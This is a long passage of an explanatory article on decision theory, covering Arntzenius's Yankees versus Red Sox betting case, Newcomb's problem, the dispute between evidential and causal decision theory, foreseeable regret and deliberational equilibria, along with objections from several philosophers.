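# The Yankees versus Red Sox case and foreseeable regret in decision theory

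## The baseball bets and the two decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know what will happen. In the Yankees versus Red Sox case, a thought experiment in that field, a bettor learns before every bet whether she will win it, yet she loses money on average. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius (2007) used the case in a dispute between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). His paper *No Regrets*, published in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 2008, defends the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions.

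Arntzenius made the bettor a follower of EDT to answer a long-standing argument for the theory. Supporters had argued that EDT must be right because its followers end up richer in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, but the bettor foreseeably ends up poorer.

### One average, two kinds of credence

Both theories use credences and utilities to calculate the expected utility of an act. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how much she values an outcome, and in the cases below it equals the dollar amount. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a credence. The theories disagree about which credence to use.

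EDT uses her credence in the outcome conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × U(O), summed over the outcomes O.

Here Cr(O | A) is her credence in O on the supposition that she does A. The result measures how good it would be to learn that she had done A. Critics of EDT think this is the wrong thing to measure, because an act can be a sign of something good that it does nothing to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls such an act auspicious but not efficacious.

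CDT keeps the signs out. In David Lewis's version, the agent first lists the causal situations she might be in, which differ in how outcomes depend on what she does. The list is a partition, meaning that exactly one of the situations is actual. She works out the expected utility of the act within each situation K, and then averages using her plain, unconditional credences in the situations:

CU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × EU<sub>K</sub>(A), summed over the causal situations K.

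This number is the act's causal utility. EU<sub>K</sub>(A) is calculated with the EDT formula, except that she supposes K as well as A. Because the weight is Cr(K) rather than Cr(K | A), anything the act merely indicates about the situation does not affect its causal utility.

The two formulas usually lead to the same choice, but not in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Arntzenius's version, you may take the first of two boxes or take both. The second box contains $1. A predictor has put $10 in the first box if he expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if he expected you to take both. You think he is 90% likely to have predicted correctly, whichever choice you make.

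| | First box holds $10 | First box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first box alone | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

By EDT's formula, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, so a follower of EDT takes one box. For CDT, the two columns are the causal situations, since nothing you do now can change what is in the first box. If p is your credence that the box is full, taking one box has a causal utility of 10p and taking both has 10p + 1. Taking both pays a dollar more in either column, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever p is.

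The two theories can conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that when the uncertain prize is ten times the certain one, the theories conflict at any accuracy above 55%. With the more familiar prizes of a million and a thousand dollars, the threshold is 50.05%. Neal also observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on which choice is right.

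### If you're so smart

If many people play the small version many times, one-boxers will predictably average $9 a round and two-boxers $2. This is the basis of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which holds that a decision theory is mistaken if its followers foreseeably end up poorer than those of a rival. In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), Ahmed and Price call it the best-known argument for EDT before attacking the baseball case.

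In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells prefers to treat the argument for EDT as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, one-boxers get richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers do not. The argument could instead start from the premise that the rational choice is the one with the highest expected return. But Wells points out that an option's expected return, in this sense, is its value under EDT, so that premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

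In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because by the time they chose, there was no million for them to decline. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Wells supports this reply with a similar case, in which an observer fills the box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take both, the one-boxers will get rich, but nobody would credit their judgement, since each of them left a thousand dollars behind.

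Lewis did not think this settled the matter. He tried to reverse the argument by imagining a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns. There can be no such predictor. Once people believe the announcement, making that choice is good news, so EDT favours it. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could enrich people for being irrational, unless he did it by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff. Two-boxers lacked a case in which followers of EDT do worse and can see in advance that they will.

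### Harry's two bets

Arntzenius built the case from an example he had already used for another purpose. Harry must take one of two bets on a Yankees versus Red Sox game, and his credence that the Yankees will win is 0.9. If he bets on the Yankees, he wins $1 or loses $2, and if he bets on the Red Sox, he wins $2 or loses $1.

This looks like an easy decision, and it is, provided that Harry sorts the possibilities sensibly. He might sort them by who wins the game, or by whether he wins his bet:

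| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | I win my bet | I lose my bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |

If Harry sorts the possibilities by who wins the game, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 and the Red Sox bet is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, so he should bet on the Yankees. If he instead sorts them by whether he wins his bet, and his credence that he will win is w, the Yankees bet is worth w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2 and the Red Sox bet is worth 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. The Red Sox bet is then worth exactly a dollar more, whatever w is.

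Arntzenius used Harry's case to criticize a style of decision theory that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. It weights situations by unconditional credences, as CDT does, but has no rule about which situations to list. It needs one, because otherwise its recommendations to Harry change with how he describes his prospects.

The bad argument for betting on the Red Sox looks just like the two-boxer's argument. In each of the last two columns of Harry's table, the lower row beats the upper row by a dollar, as it does in the Newcomb table. Anyone who takes both boxes for that reason needs to explain why Harry should not bet on the Red Sox.

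The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example of the same mistake. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He has forgotten that studying affects whether he passes. Harry makes a similar mistake when he uses the same chance of winning, w, for both bets, although it is 0.9 if he backs the Yankees and 0.1 if he backs the Red Sox.

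EDT and CDT repair the fault in different ways. A follower of EDT uses those two conditional credences in place of w, and the values return to 0.7 and −0.7 even in the columns about winning and losing. It no longer matters how she sorts the possibilities. A follower of CDT keeps unconditional credences and restricts the list to causal situations. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, both theories need situations that are independent of the act, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence.

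Arntzenius attributes the problem to correlation between the partition and the choice of bet. Suppose that in a large population of bettors, half partition the outcomes by who wins the game and always bet on the Yankees, while the other half partition them by whether they win their bet and always bet on the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games whichever team people bet on, so the result of the game isn't correlated with the choice of bet. Whether a bettor wins is correlated with that choice, because Yankees bets win 90% of the time and Red Sox bets win 10% of the time. Arntzenius shows that if a partition is uncorrelated with the acts, and the agent's credences match the actual frequencies, then the act with the highest causal utility also has the highest average payoff. This isn't guaranteed when the partition is correlated with the acts.

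Arntzenius admits that, as a general rule, this would defeat the case for two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers mostly find the box full and two-boxers mostly find it empty, so the partition by the contents of the box is correlated with the act. His final proposal keeps the rule only for normal circumstances, in which an agent should pick a causal partition that she expects to be uncorrelated with her acts. He treats Newcomb's problem as an exception.

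That is a concession, because it means correlation cannot be all that is wrong with Harry's second partition. Causation explains the problem better, because once the result of the game is given, Harry's choice of bet settles whether "I win my bet" is true, while nobody's choice settles what is in the box. Lewis's causal situations are complete accounts of how the outcomes depend on what the agent does, and "I win my bet" is not one, since it leaves open what the other bet would have paid. So CDT can reject that partition without testing for correlation. A one-boxer will reply that this only restates the view that causation is what matters, and so far that reply is fair.

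### Mary and the predictor

Mary follows EDT and bets on a long series of these games at the same odds as Harry. She is sure that the Yankees will win 90% of them. With no other information, she would back the Yankees every time. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor, who knows both what she will choose and how the game will end, tells her whether she will win or lose.

Suppose he tells her that she will lose. She would then lose $2 if she backed the Yankees and $1 if she backed the Red Sox. Her expected utilities are therefore −2 and −1, so she backs the Red Sox.

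Suppose instead he tells her that she will win. A winning bet on the Yankees pays $1 and a winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2, so her expected utilities are 1 and 2. She bets on the Red Sox again.

So Mary always bets on the Red Sox, who lose nine games out of ten. Over a hundred typical games she loses $1 ninety times and wins $2 ten times, for a net loss of $70, or $0.70 a game. The predictor never lies to her, and before ninety of those games he tells her that she is about to lose.

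A follower of CDT who sorts the possibilities by the result of the game bets on the Yankees every time, as Harry should have done, and averages a gain of 0.7. His credence that the Yankees will win stays at 0.9 after the announcement, so the causal utilities are still 0.7 for betting on the Yankees and −0.7 for betting on the Red Sox. His credence stays the same only if the announcement gives him no evidence about the game. Arntzenius ensures this in a footnote by assuming that the bettor has no credences about which bet he will place.

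The predictor's announcement tells Mary which cell of Harry's bad partition she is in. Before the announcement, EDT avoids the problem with that partition because it uses her credence in winning conditional on each bet, which is 0.9 for the Yankees and 0.1 for the Red Sox. Her calculation reflects the teams' strength only through these two numbers. Both become 1 once she knows that she will win, or 0 once she knows that she will lose. Either way, the teams' strength no longer affects her calculation, and she is comparing two entries in a single column of Harry's table, where the Red Sox bet is always a dollar better.

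Mary's own choice has also become evidence about the game. If she knows that she will win her bet, then betting on the Red Sox is conclusive evidence that they will win, though it does nothing to help them. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* isolates this feature in another case. One of two Christmas presents contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and one present is yours. You have a decorative sticker to put on either of them, and an oracle truthfully tells you that whichever present you put it on contains the toy. Putting the sticker on your own present is excellent news for you, but it doesn't change what is inside. In both cases the forecast describes the future in terms of the agent's own choice, so she seems able to control the outcome by choosing which outcome the forecast refers to. The cases differ in that placing the sticker is free, while Mary pays for her bet.

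The announcement also keeps Lewis's proof from ruling out the case. Lewis showed that a follower of EDT cannot expect, at the moment of choice, that the option EDT rejects will pay better. Once Mary has heard the announcement, she expects the Red Sox bet to pay better, but beforehand she can foresee a string of losses. Among other points, critics have challenged Arntzenius on whether a loss that is foreseeable only before the announcement should count against EDT.

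### Boxes with nothing hidden

Arntzenius gives a second example, in which neither theory does well. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which players see into both boxes before they choose. The predictor still puts $10 in the first box only for people who will take that box alone, even when they can see the $1 in the other. Since players already know what the first box holds, taking both boxes is worth a dollar more under both EDT and CDT. The predictor foresees that followers of either theory will take both, so they find the first box empty and leave with $1. People who would leave the visible dollar behind find $10 in the first box and leave with that.

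Arntzenius calls those people insane, and thinks it obvious that their money does not show that they are more rational than anybody else. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, credits the argument to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had published it in 1978. Neal mentions a gap in the set-up. If someone resolves to take both boxes when the first is full and only the first when it is empty, no prediction about her can come true. This does not affect the comparison, which needs only people who do the same thing whatever they see.

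This example is in one way more uncomfortable for a defender of EDT than Mary's. It does not depend on how a causal bettor forms his credences, and it turns the wealth argument against EDT itself. If being foreseeably poorer is enough to refute a theory, then EDT is refuted along with CDT. The bettors who end up richer are people both sides regard as irrational.

Arntzenius uses both examples only to rebut the wealth argument. He does not conclude that CDT is right because its followers do better at baseball, which would conflict with his earlier claim that rational people need not always maximize their average winnings. His case against EDT comes earlier in the paper and rests on Weak Desire Reflection, the requirement that merely learning evidence should not change an option's desirability in a direction one can predict. He proposes a new theory, deliberational decision theory, because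 CDT's followers can face decisions that they will regret as soon as they have made them, which he considers a fault in CDT. Mary's case is not his reason for proposing it.

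## Foreseeable regret and deliberational decision theory

Arntzenius begins his own case against EDT with a maxim against foreseeable regret. He calls it Piaf's maxim, after Édith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien". To test a decision theory against the maxim, he needs an exact version, which he models on a rule about belief.

That rule, Belief Reflection, comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. It requires your present credence to equal the average of the credences you might have later, each weighted by how likely you think it is. If tonight's forecast will move your credence in rain to either 0.8 or 0.2, and you think the two equally likely, your credence now should be 0.5. Desire Reflection makes the same demand of desirability:

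Des<sub>now</sub>(X) = E<sub>now</sub>(Des<sub>later</sub>(X)).

Here Des(X) measures how strongly the person wants X, all things considered, and E is an expected value. The desirability of an act is its expected utility for a follower of EDT and its causal utility for a follower of CDT.

The principle allows tastes to change, so you can like bananas today and know that you will like oranges tomorrow. But it forbids preferring today to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will prefer to receive an orange. Someone with such preferences might pay a merchant 10 cents today to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. Arntzenius admits that a customer who foresaw this could refuse the first trade, so the threat of exploitation does not prove the principle, but he still finds such preferences deeply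 worrying.

His argument needs only Weak Desire Reflection, which says that merely learning evidence should not produce a violation of Desire Reflection. He defends it by imagining a friend who started with the same credences and utilities as you and has since learned something more. The friend may not tell you what he learned, but he may advise you what to do, and surely you should take his advice. Your future self is such a friend if she differs from you only in having more evidence, so you should already value your options as you expect her to value them.

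### How a follower of EDT changes her mind

To show that EDT violates the weak principle, Arntzenius alters Newcomb's problem so that the chooser sees the contents of the boxes after choosing but before anyone carries out her choice. She types her choice into a computer, and an hour later a game-master reads it and hands over the money. During that hour she looks into the boxes. By then she is no longer quite sure what she typed, so she can still ask how good each choice would be.

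Before she looks, taking one box is worth $9 to her and taking both is worth $2. If she finds the first box empty, the values become $0 and $1. If she finds $10 in it, they become $10 and $11. So even while taking one box is worth $7 more to her, she knows that taking both will be worth $1 more once she looks, whatever she finds.

The case does not depend on the hazy memory. Arntzenius suggests that the chooser could instead be thinking about the choice of someone who shares her bank account. One might also object that it makes no sense to calculate the expected utility of an act already done. Arntzenius replies that the formula still gives a number, and that in other cases the information comes before the act.

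The baseball case is one of these, although he does not use it for this purpose. Before the announcement, Mary values the Yankees bet at 0.7 and the Red Sox bet at −0.7, so the Yankees bet leads by 1.4. After either announcement, the Red Sox bet leads by 1. She can predict this reversal before the announcement. She cannot attribute it to a change in the scale on which she measures desirability, because such a change cannot reverse which bet she prefers.

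The trouble comes from the conditional credences in EDT's formula. Let I stand for each piece of information she might receive. Her present credence in an outcome O, given an act A, is

Cr(O | A) = Σ Cr(I | A) × Cr(O | A & I),

while the value she should expect that credence to have later is

Σ Cr(I) × Cr(O | A & I).

The two sums differ only in their weights, Cr(I | A) and Cr(I), and they can have different values when the information is correlated with the act. Suppose Mary is nearly certain, before the announcement, that she will back the Red Sox. Then her credence that she will hear "you will win" is about 0.1. Her current credence that the Yankees will win if she backs them is 0.9. That credence will rise to 1 if she hears that she will win and fall to 0 if she hears that she will lose, so its expected later value is about 0.1.

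A follower of CDT avoids this because he weights causal situations by unconditional credences, which obey Belief Reflection. If each act has a definite outcome in each situation, evidence can change only those weights, and the expected change is zero. An act's expected later causal utility therefore equals its present causal utility. If outcomes depend partly on chance, Arntzenius also requires that each situation, together with an act, fix the chances of the outcomes, that the agent know those chances, and that the agent's evidence concern only what happens before he acts. The baseball case doesn't need these conditions, since the winner and the choice of bet together fix the payoff.

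Bad methods can satisfy Weak Desire Reflection too, though. Harry's bad way of sorting the possibilities, by whether he wins his bet, also uses unconditional credences and satisfies the principle. It makes the Red Sox bet a dollar better both before and after any news. A bettor who reasons this way loses money steadily and never changes his mind. The principle detects predictable reversals, and a method can be consistently wrong without producing any.

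### Psycho Johnny

CDT satisfies the weak principle, but Arntzenius argues that its followers can still violate Piaf's maxim. He borrows an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny has a button that will kill all psychos. He would like them dead, but he cares much more about not dying himself. Pushing the button is worth −100 to him if he is a psycho and 10 if he is not, and not pushing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psycho is only 0.01, but he thinks only a psycho would be likely to push. His credence that he is a psycho is 0.9 conditional on pushing and 0 conditional on not pushing.

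At first, pushing has a causal utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so if Johnny follows CDT, he decides to push. Once he is sure that he will push, his credence that he is a psycho rises to 0.9, and the causal utility of pushing falls to −89. (The paper's figure of −80 is an arithmetical error.) He now wishes he had decided not to push. But if he decides not to, he becomes sure that he is not a psycho, and the causal utility of pushing rises to 10. This is called decision instability, because whichever option he decides on, he then prefers the other.

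Johnny can satisfy Weak Desire Reflection and still be certain to regret his choice. His starting credences imply a 1/90 probability that he will push, because 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.01. The average of −89 and 10, weighted by 1/90 and 89/90, is 8.9. So learning what he will do does not shift the value of pushing in a predictable direction, yet anything he might learn would make him prefer the act he did not choose. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, accordingly treats the complaints about Johnny and about EDT as separate uses of the idea of regret.

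Many people feel that Johnny would be foolish to push. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about that, and he thinks a defender of CDT could dismiss the feeling, as in Newcomb's problem. He objects instead to the regret. A follower of EDT would not push the button, since pushing has an expected utility of −89. He would not regret this choice as long as deliberation left his conditional credences unchanged.

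### Deliberating in small steps

Arntzenius proposes that deliberation need not end in certainty about what one will do. When Johnny finds that pushing looks better, he slightly raises his credence that he will push. This makes him think he is more likely to be a psycho, which makes pushing look less attractive. He recalculates with the new credences and keeps adjusting them until they are in equilibrium, meaning that he has no reason to change them.

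If p is Johnny's credence that he will push, his credence that he is a psycho is 0.9p, and the causal utility of pushing is

−100 × 0.9p + 10 × (1 − 0.9p) = 10 − 99p.

At p = 0.05 pushing is worth 5.05, so Johnny should raise p. At p = 0.2 it is worth −9.8, so p is too high. He is indifferent when p = 10/99, about 0.101, and his credence that he is a psycho is then 1/11. The paper gives probabilities of 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psycho. These cannot be right, because pushing would still be worth 1 and Johnny would have reason to keep raising p, but the error does not affect the argument.

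In general, the agent compares each act with the status quo, which is the average of the acts' utilities weighted by her credences that she will do them. She may raise her credence only in acts that are better than the status quo, and her total credence in those acts must go up. Arntzenius allows the utilities to be evidential or causal, and recommends the causal version. The most natural way to update her other credences is to hold fixed her credences conditional on each act, as Johnny does, but Arntzenius does not require this.

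An equilibrium exists whenever the adjustment rule is continuous, meaning that it never turns a tiny difference in credences into a sudden jump. With two acts, the agent's credence in one of them is a number from 0 to 1. Because the rule is continuous and cannot move 0 down or 1 up, there must be at least one number in the range, possibly 0 or 1, that it leaves unchanged. For any finite number of acts and situations, Arntzenius appeals to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The possible credences form a finite-dimensional space that is convex (the line between any two points stays inside it) and compact (closed and bounded). Brouwer proved that any continuous map from such a space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

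The argument doesn't cover a predictor who pays only people whose final credences fall short of certainty, because an arbitrarily small change in credence could then change the payment abruptly. Arntzenius thinks the laws of nature plausibly rule out such a predictor.

There may also be several equilibria, and someone adjusting step by step might get stuck in a poor one. Here Arntzenius drops the step-by-step story, calling it a crutch. An ideally rational person would never have wrong credences to correct, so she is always in equilibrium. He adds that no other equilibrium has a higher utility than hers.

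Arntzenius describes this part of the paper as "little more than an exposition" of work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Deliberational decision theory appeals to both of them partly because of its link with game theory. If players start with the same credences, treat one another's acts as uncorrelated, and know one another's adjustment rules, their deliberational equilibria are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

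He is less comfortable about what it means to end deliberation with a credence of 10/99 in pushing. He suggests that making what game theorists call a mixed decision is simply having such credences at the end of rational deliberation. He doesn't take it to mean handing the choice to a randomizing device set to 10/99, because people seldom have such a device, and if they did, every setting would be a further option, so they would face a different problem. On his view, decision theory would provide a standard for a person's credences about her acts, and no longer for the acts themselves. He admits that this is odd, "to say the least."

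*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) treats Arntzenius's theory as prescribing a mixed act, which in one example means fleeing with probability 0.474, and contrasts it with models by Skyrms and Huttegger in which the agent is undecided. On the view Arntzenius tentatively prefers, however, 0.474 would be the agent's credence that they will flee, and his theory would also leave the agent undecided.

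### Mary in equilibrium

In the baseball case, Arntzenius had to assume that the bettor had no credences about his own bet in order to credit a follower of CDT with average winnings of 0.7 a game. Deliberational decision theory is about those credences, so anyone applying it to Mary must drop the assumption. Arntzenius does not do the short calculation that this requires.

Let y be her credence that she will back the Yankees. If she has heard that she will lose, the Yankees win only if she backs the Red Sox, so her credence in a Yankees win is 1 − y. The Yankees bet then has a causal utility of 1 − 3y and the Red Sox bet has 3y − 1. The more confident she is that she will back one team, the higher the causal utility of backing the other, and the only equilibrium is at y = 1/3.

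If she has heard that she will win, her credence in a Yankees win is y. The Yankees bet is worth 3y − 2 and the Red Sox bet is worth 2 − 3y. In this case, leaning towards a team raises the value of betting on it, and there are three equilibria.

| Announcement | Equilibrium credence in backing the Yankees | Yankees bet | Red Sox bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will lose" | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| "You will win" | 0 | −2 | 2 |
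| "You will win" | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| "You will win" | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The best of the three equilibria is certainty that she will back the Red Sox, which is worth 2. So if a deliberational causal decision theorist is told "you will win" and follows the rule for choosing among equilibria, she makes the same bet as a follower of EDT.

This means that she does no better than Mary does under EDT. Suppose the Yankees are going to win. If she were going to back them, the predictor would have to tell her that she will win her bet, but hearing that would make her back the Red Sox. So in every game the Yankees win, she must hear that she will lose, back the Red Sox, and lose $1. Even if she collects $2 in all the other games, she loses an average of $0.70 per game, as Mary does. Her equilibrium credence of 1/3 that she will back the Yankees also does not match her behaviour, since she can back them in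 at most a tenth of the games that she hears she will lose. The causal bettor who beats Mary therefore does not follow the theory Arntzenius ends up recommending.

Other causal theories disagree about what Mary should do when told she will win. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) sorts them by what they recommend when each option looks better to someone who expects to take it. Arntzenius's rule agrees with EDT in these cases. Gallow and several others add up each option's payoffs across the two situations, which gives −1 for the Yankees and 1 for the Red Sox, so they would also back the Red Sox. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either option. For James Joyce, the answer depends on where deliberation starts, so Mary would back the Yankees only if her initial credence that she will do so is above 2/3.

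Gallow examines two decisions that behave like Mary's. In the first, you may flip a coin biased towards heads, winning $90 on heads and losing $90 on tails, or flip another coin with nothing at stake. An oracle tells you that whichever coin you flip will land tails. The bet looks good if you expect to decline it and bad once your credence that you will take it exceeds 1/4. In the second, an oracle tells a poor man about to go into battle that he will survive. Buying armour then looks worthwhile if he expects to buy it, and wasteful if he does not.

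Gallow thinks it is a flaw in CDT that its advice depends on such expectations, but he denies that oracles cause the problem, because it also arises with ordinary predictions. He also thinks the calculations get something right, and suggests imagining a friend making the choice while you know more than she does. If a friend in Mary's position has heard that she will lose, then whichever team she bets on, the other bet would have won. She is right to think she could have done better, even though she was sure to lose.

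### Whether foreseeable regret is irrational

Plommer argues that the equilibrium does not even remove the regret, because Johnny must still either push or not, and whichever he does, he will wish he were doing the other. Plommer's main objection, though, is that deliberational theory misvalues the mixed decision. The theory values it at the average of the two acts, which in equilibrium is 0. But Johnny's credence is 1/11 that he will push and die and 1/99 that he will push and survive. By Plommer's method, the mixed decision is worth −100/11 + 10/99, or about −9, so Johnny would rather do either act for certain. There is a similar gap in Mary's case. After she is told "you will lose", the theory values her state at 0, although she is sure to lose and her credences imply an average loss of $1.33.

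This objection applies when the evidence depends on what the agent finally does, not just on the probabilities she assigns. Arntzenius could answer that, on his view, a mixed decision is only a state of belief, so Johnny has no further option to regret taking. That seems right, but it leaves Arntzenius with no answer to the regret Johnny feels when he acts.

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts much the same equilibrium but rejects the maxim. On his account, CDT never recommended that Johnny push on the basis of the 8.9. An agent should act on her causal utilities only once they reflect all the evidence freely available to her about what her acts would cause, including her own inclinations. Acting on the first calculation is like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at your face-down card. Joyce therefore denies that CDT needs a deliberational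 supplement, because it already requires Johnny to reason his way to equilibrium, where the acts are equally good and he may do either.

Johnny will regret whichever act he chooses, but Joyce thinks foreseeable regret matters only when it changes how good the act looks now. If an expert warns you that you will regret eating a very hot pepper, you learn something about the pepper, and you should not eat it. In equilibrium, Johnny learns nothing new about whether he is a psycho from knowing that he will regret pushing. He also has to ask whether the facts would warrant the regret. His credence that he would be right to regret pushing is 1/11, with 100 at stake, and his credence that he would be right to regret not pushing is 10/11, with 10 at stake, so the two risks balance exactly.

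This is a good reply to the charge that CDT leaves Johnny without guidance. It also makes Piaf's maxim hard to motivate by appeal to a better-informed friend. A friend who knew only what Johnny had decided would always advise the opposite, and Johnny cannot follow that advice without changing the decision it was based on. The reply does not show that the maxim is false, since Arntzenius could insist that a choice one is certain to regret is defective however the risks balance.

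Cases like this do not require psychos or infallible predictors. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, starts from a principle close to Arntzenius's maxim: it is irrational to make a decision if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret not having made a different one. The principle supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer will immediately regret leaving the visible money. But suppose you can take one of two closed boxes, and someone has put a thousand dollars in the one he expected you to leave. He only has to guess better than chance, as a friend might. Whichever box you choose, you will immediately think the money is more likely to be in the other.

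Either every choice here is irrational or the principle is false, and Pruss leans towards the second. He suggests the weaker principle that learning you have *rationally* made a decision never makes regret rationally required. Choosing either box can then be neither rational nor irrational, whereas Joyce would call both choices rational. The weaker principle also gives two-boxers less support, because it still implies that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not rational but no longer implies that taking both is rational.

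## Objections to the predictor and to the averages

Mary's losses count against the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument only if her story is possible and her average winnings are a fair test of EDT. Ahmed and Price dispute both points in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*. They argue that the case is subtly incoherent. They rely here on Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964), which discusses when someone can coherently believe in backward causation, where an effect precedes its cause. They also argue that Arntzenius averaged the payoffs over the wrong population of acts.

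### Announcements that cannot be true

One problem with the predictor does not depend on any theory of causation. He has to make a true announcement before every game, but Mary's bet may depend on what he announces. She has four possible policies, where a policy is a rule for which bet to make after each announcement.

| After "you will win" she backs | After "you will lose" she backs | True announcement if the Yankees win | True announcement if the Red Sox win |
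|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | Yankees | "win" | "lose" |
| Red Sox | Red Sox | "lose" | "win" |
| Yankees | Red Sox | either | none |
| Red Sox | Yankees | none | either |

In the bottom row, if the Yankees are going to win, whatever the predictor says about her bet is false. If he says that she will win, she backs the Red Sox and loses. If he says that she will lose, she backs the Yankees and wins.

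So no perfect predictor can speak before every game to a bettor with either mixed policy. Letting him stay silent removes the contradiction but changes the problem. If Mary backs the Yankees after "win" and the Red Sox after "lose", he can speak only before games the Yankees win, so she could work out the result from whether he spoke.

Mary, however, bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, and the causal bettor in Arntzenius's comparison always bets on the Yankees, so the predictor can tell both of them the truth before every game. The sequence of announcements, bets and results therefore contains no contradiction. If the case is incoherent, the fault must lie in how Mary thinks about her choice. While she deliberates, she treats both bets as open to her and assumes that the announcement will be true of whichever one she makes.

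The case doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever team Mary bets on and whichever team wins. If he tells her she will win, the expected value under EDT is about $1.00 for a Yankees bet and $1.75 for a Red Sox bet. If he tells her she will lose, it is −$1.75 for the Yankees and about −$1.00 for the Red Sox. So Mary still bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $0.70 a game.

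Leong (2021), in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, traces the mistake to Mary's assumption about the announcement. If the Yankees are going to win, and you will back them on hearing that you will win, the predictor can safely tell you that you will win. He doesn't need to know what would happen if you backed the Red Sox, because his prediction has to be true only in the actual world.

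In a game the Yankees win, Mary hears that she will lose, bets on the Red Sox, and loses $1. Had she bet on the Yankees after the same announcement, she would have won $1, and the announcement would have been false. EDT's value of −2 for the Yankees bet does not account for that possibility.

Leong thinks this damages both theories, because both apply the prediction to every option. That seems wrong about CDT, which holds fixed the game's result and the predictor's words, but not whether those words are true. EDT does apply the prediction to every option, but that isn't clearly a problem, since −2 is what Mary should expect if she backs the Yankees after this announcement. As a commenter on Leong's post replies, the prediction will be correct for whichever bet she ends up making, and she doesn't yet know which one that will be. Leong's principle explains why a causal theorist finds the −2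 irrelevant, but it doesn't show that Mary has miscalculated.

Another commenter suggests replacing the predictor with someone who promises to fix the game so that Mary wins her bet, or so that she loses it. Backing the Red Sox is then correct, and a follower of CDT would agree, because her choice of bet now influences who wins. *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, again drawing on Dummett. If declining the visible money causes the predictor to have filled the other box, CDT also recommends taking one box. The two theories disagree about Mary's bet only if we assume that it has no influence on the game.

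### Whether Mary can make up her mind

Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) also rejects the case as a counterexample to EDT, arguing that the announcement makes Mary's reasoning unstable. Suppose she hears that she will lose, and concludes that she should back the Red Sox. If she is going to back them and lose, the Yankees will win, so she should back the Yankees. But then she would win, which the announcement rules out. So the Yankees will lose, and she should back the Red Sox after all, which starts the same reasoning again.

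The argument goes wrong in the step back to the Yankees, which relies on Mary's unconditional credence that the Yankees will win. That credence does rise as she becomes more confident that she will back the Red Sox. But EDT uses only her credences conditional on each bet, so the Yankees bet stays at −2 and the Red Sox bet at −1, and her deliberation ends with the Red Sox bet. A follower of CDT does use the unconditional credence, and Wells accordingly attributes the oscillation to CDT.

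If Mary became completely certain that she would back the Red Sox, her credence that she would back the Yankees would be zero. On the usual definition, probabilities conditional on backing the Yankees would then be undefined, so EDT could not evaluate that bet. Carlsmith mentions this as a separate problem for simple versions of EDT. It can arise in any decision, not just the baseball case.

Carlsmith also asks what would happen if you practised with play money, betting however you liked. Either you could change how often the Yankees win, or something would force your bets to fit the 90% figure, or the predictor would sometimes be wrong. The table of policies shows that always backing one team in practice changes only the announcements, and the Yankees still win 90% of the time. Carlsmith's problem arises with a mixed policy, because before some games no announcement would be true.

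### Which bets to average

Ahmed and Price's objection to the average would stand even if there were no problem with the predictor. Suppose one bettor backs the Yankees in a hundred typical games and Mary backs the Red Sox in the same hundred.

| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | 90 games, +1 each | 10 games, −2 each | +0.7 |
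| Always backs the Red Sox | 10 games, +2 each | 90 games, −1 each | −0.7 |

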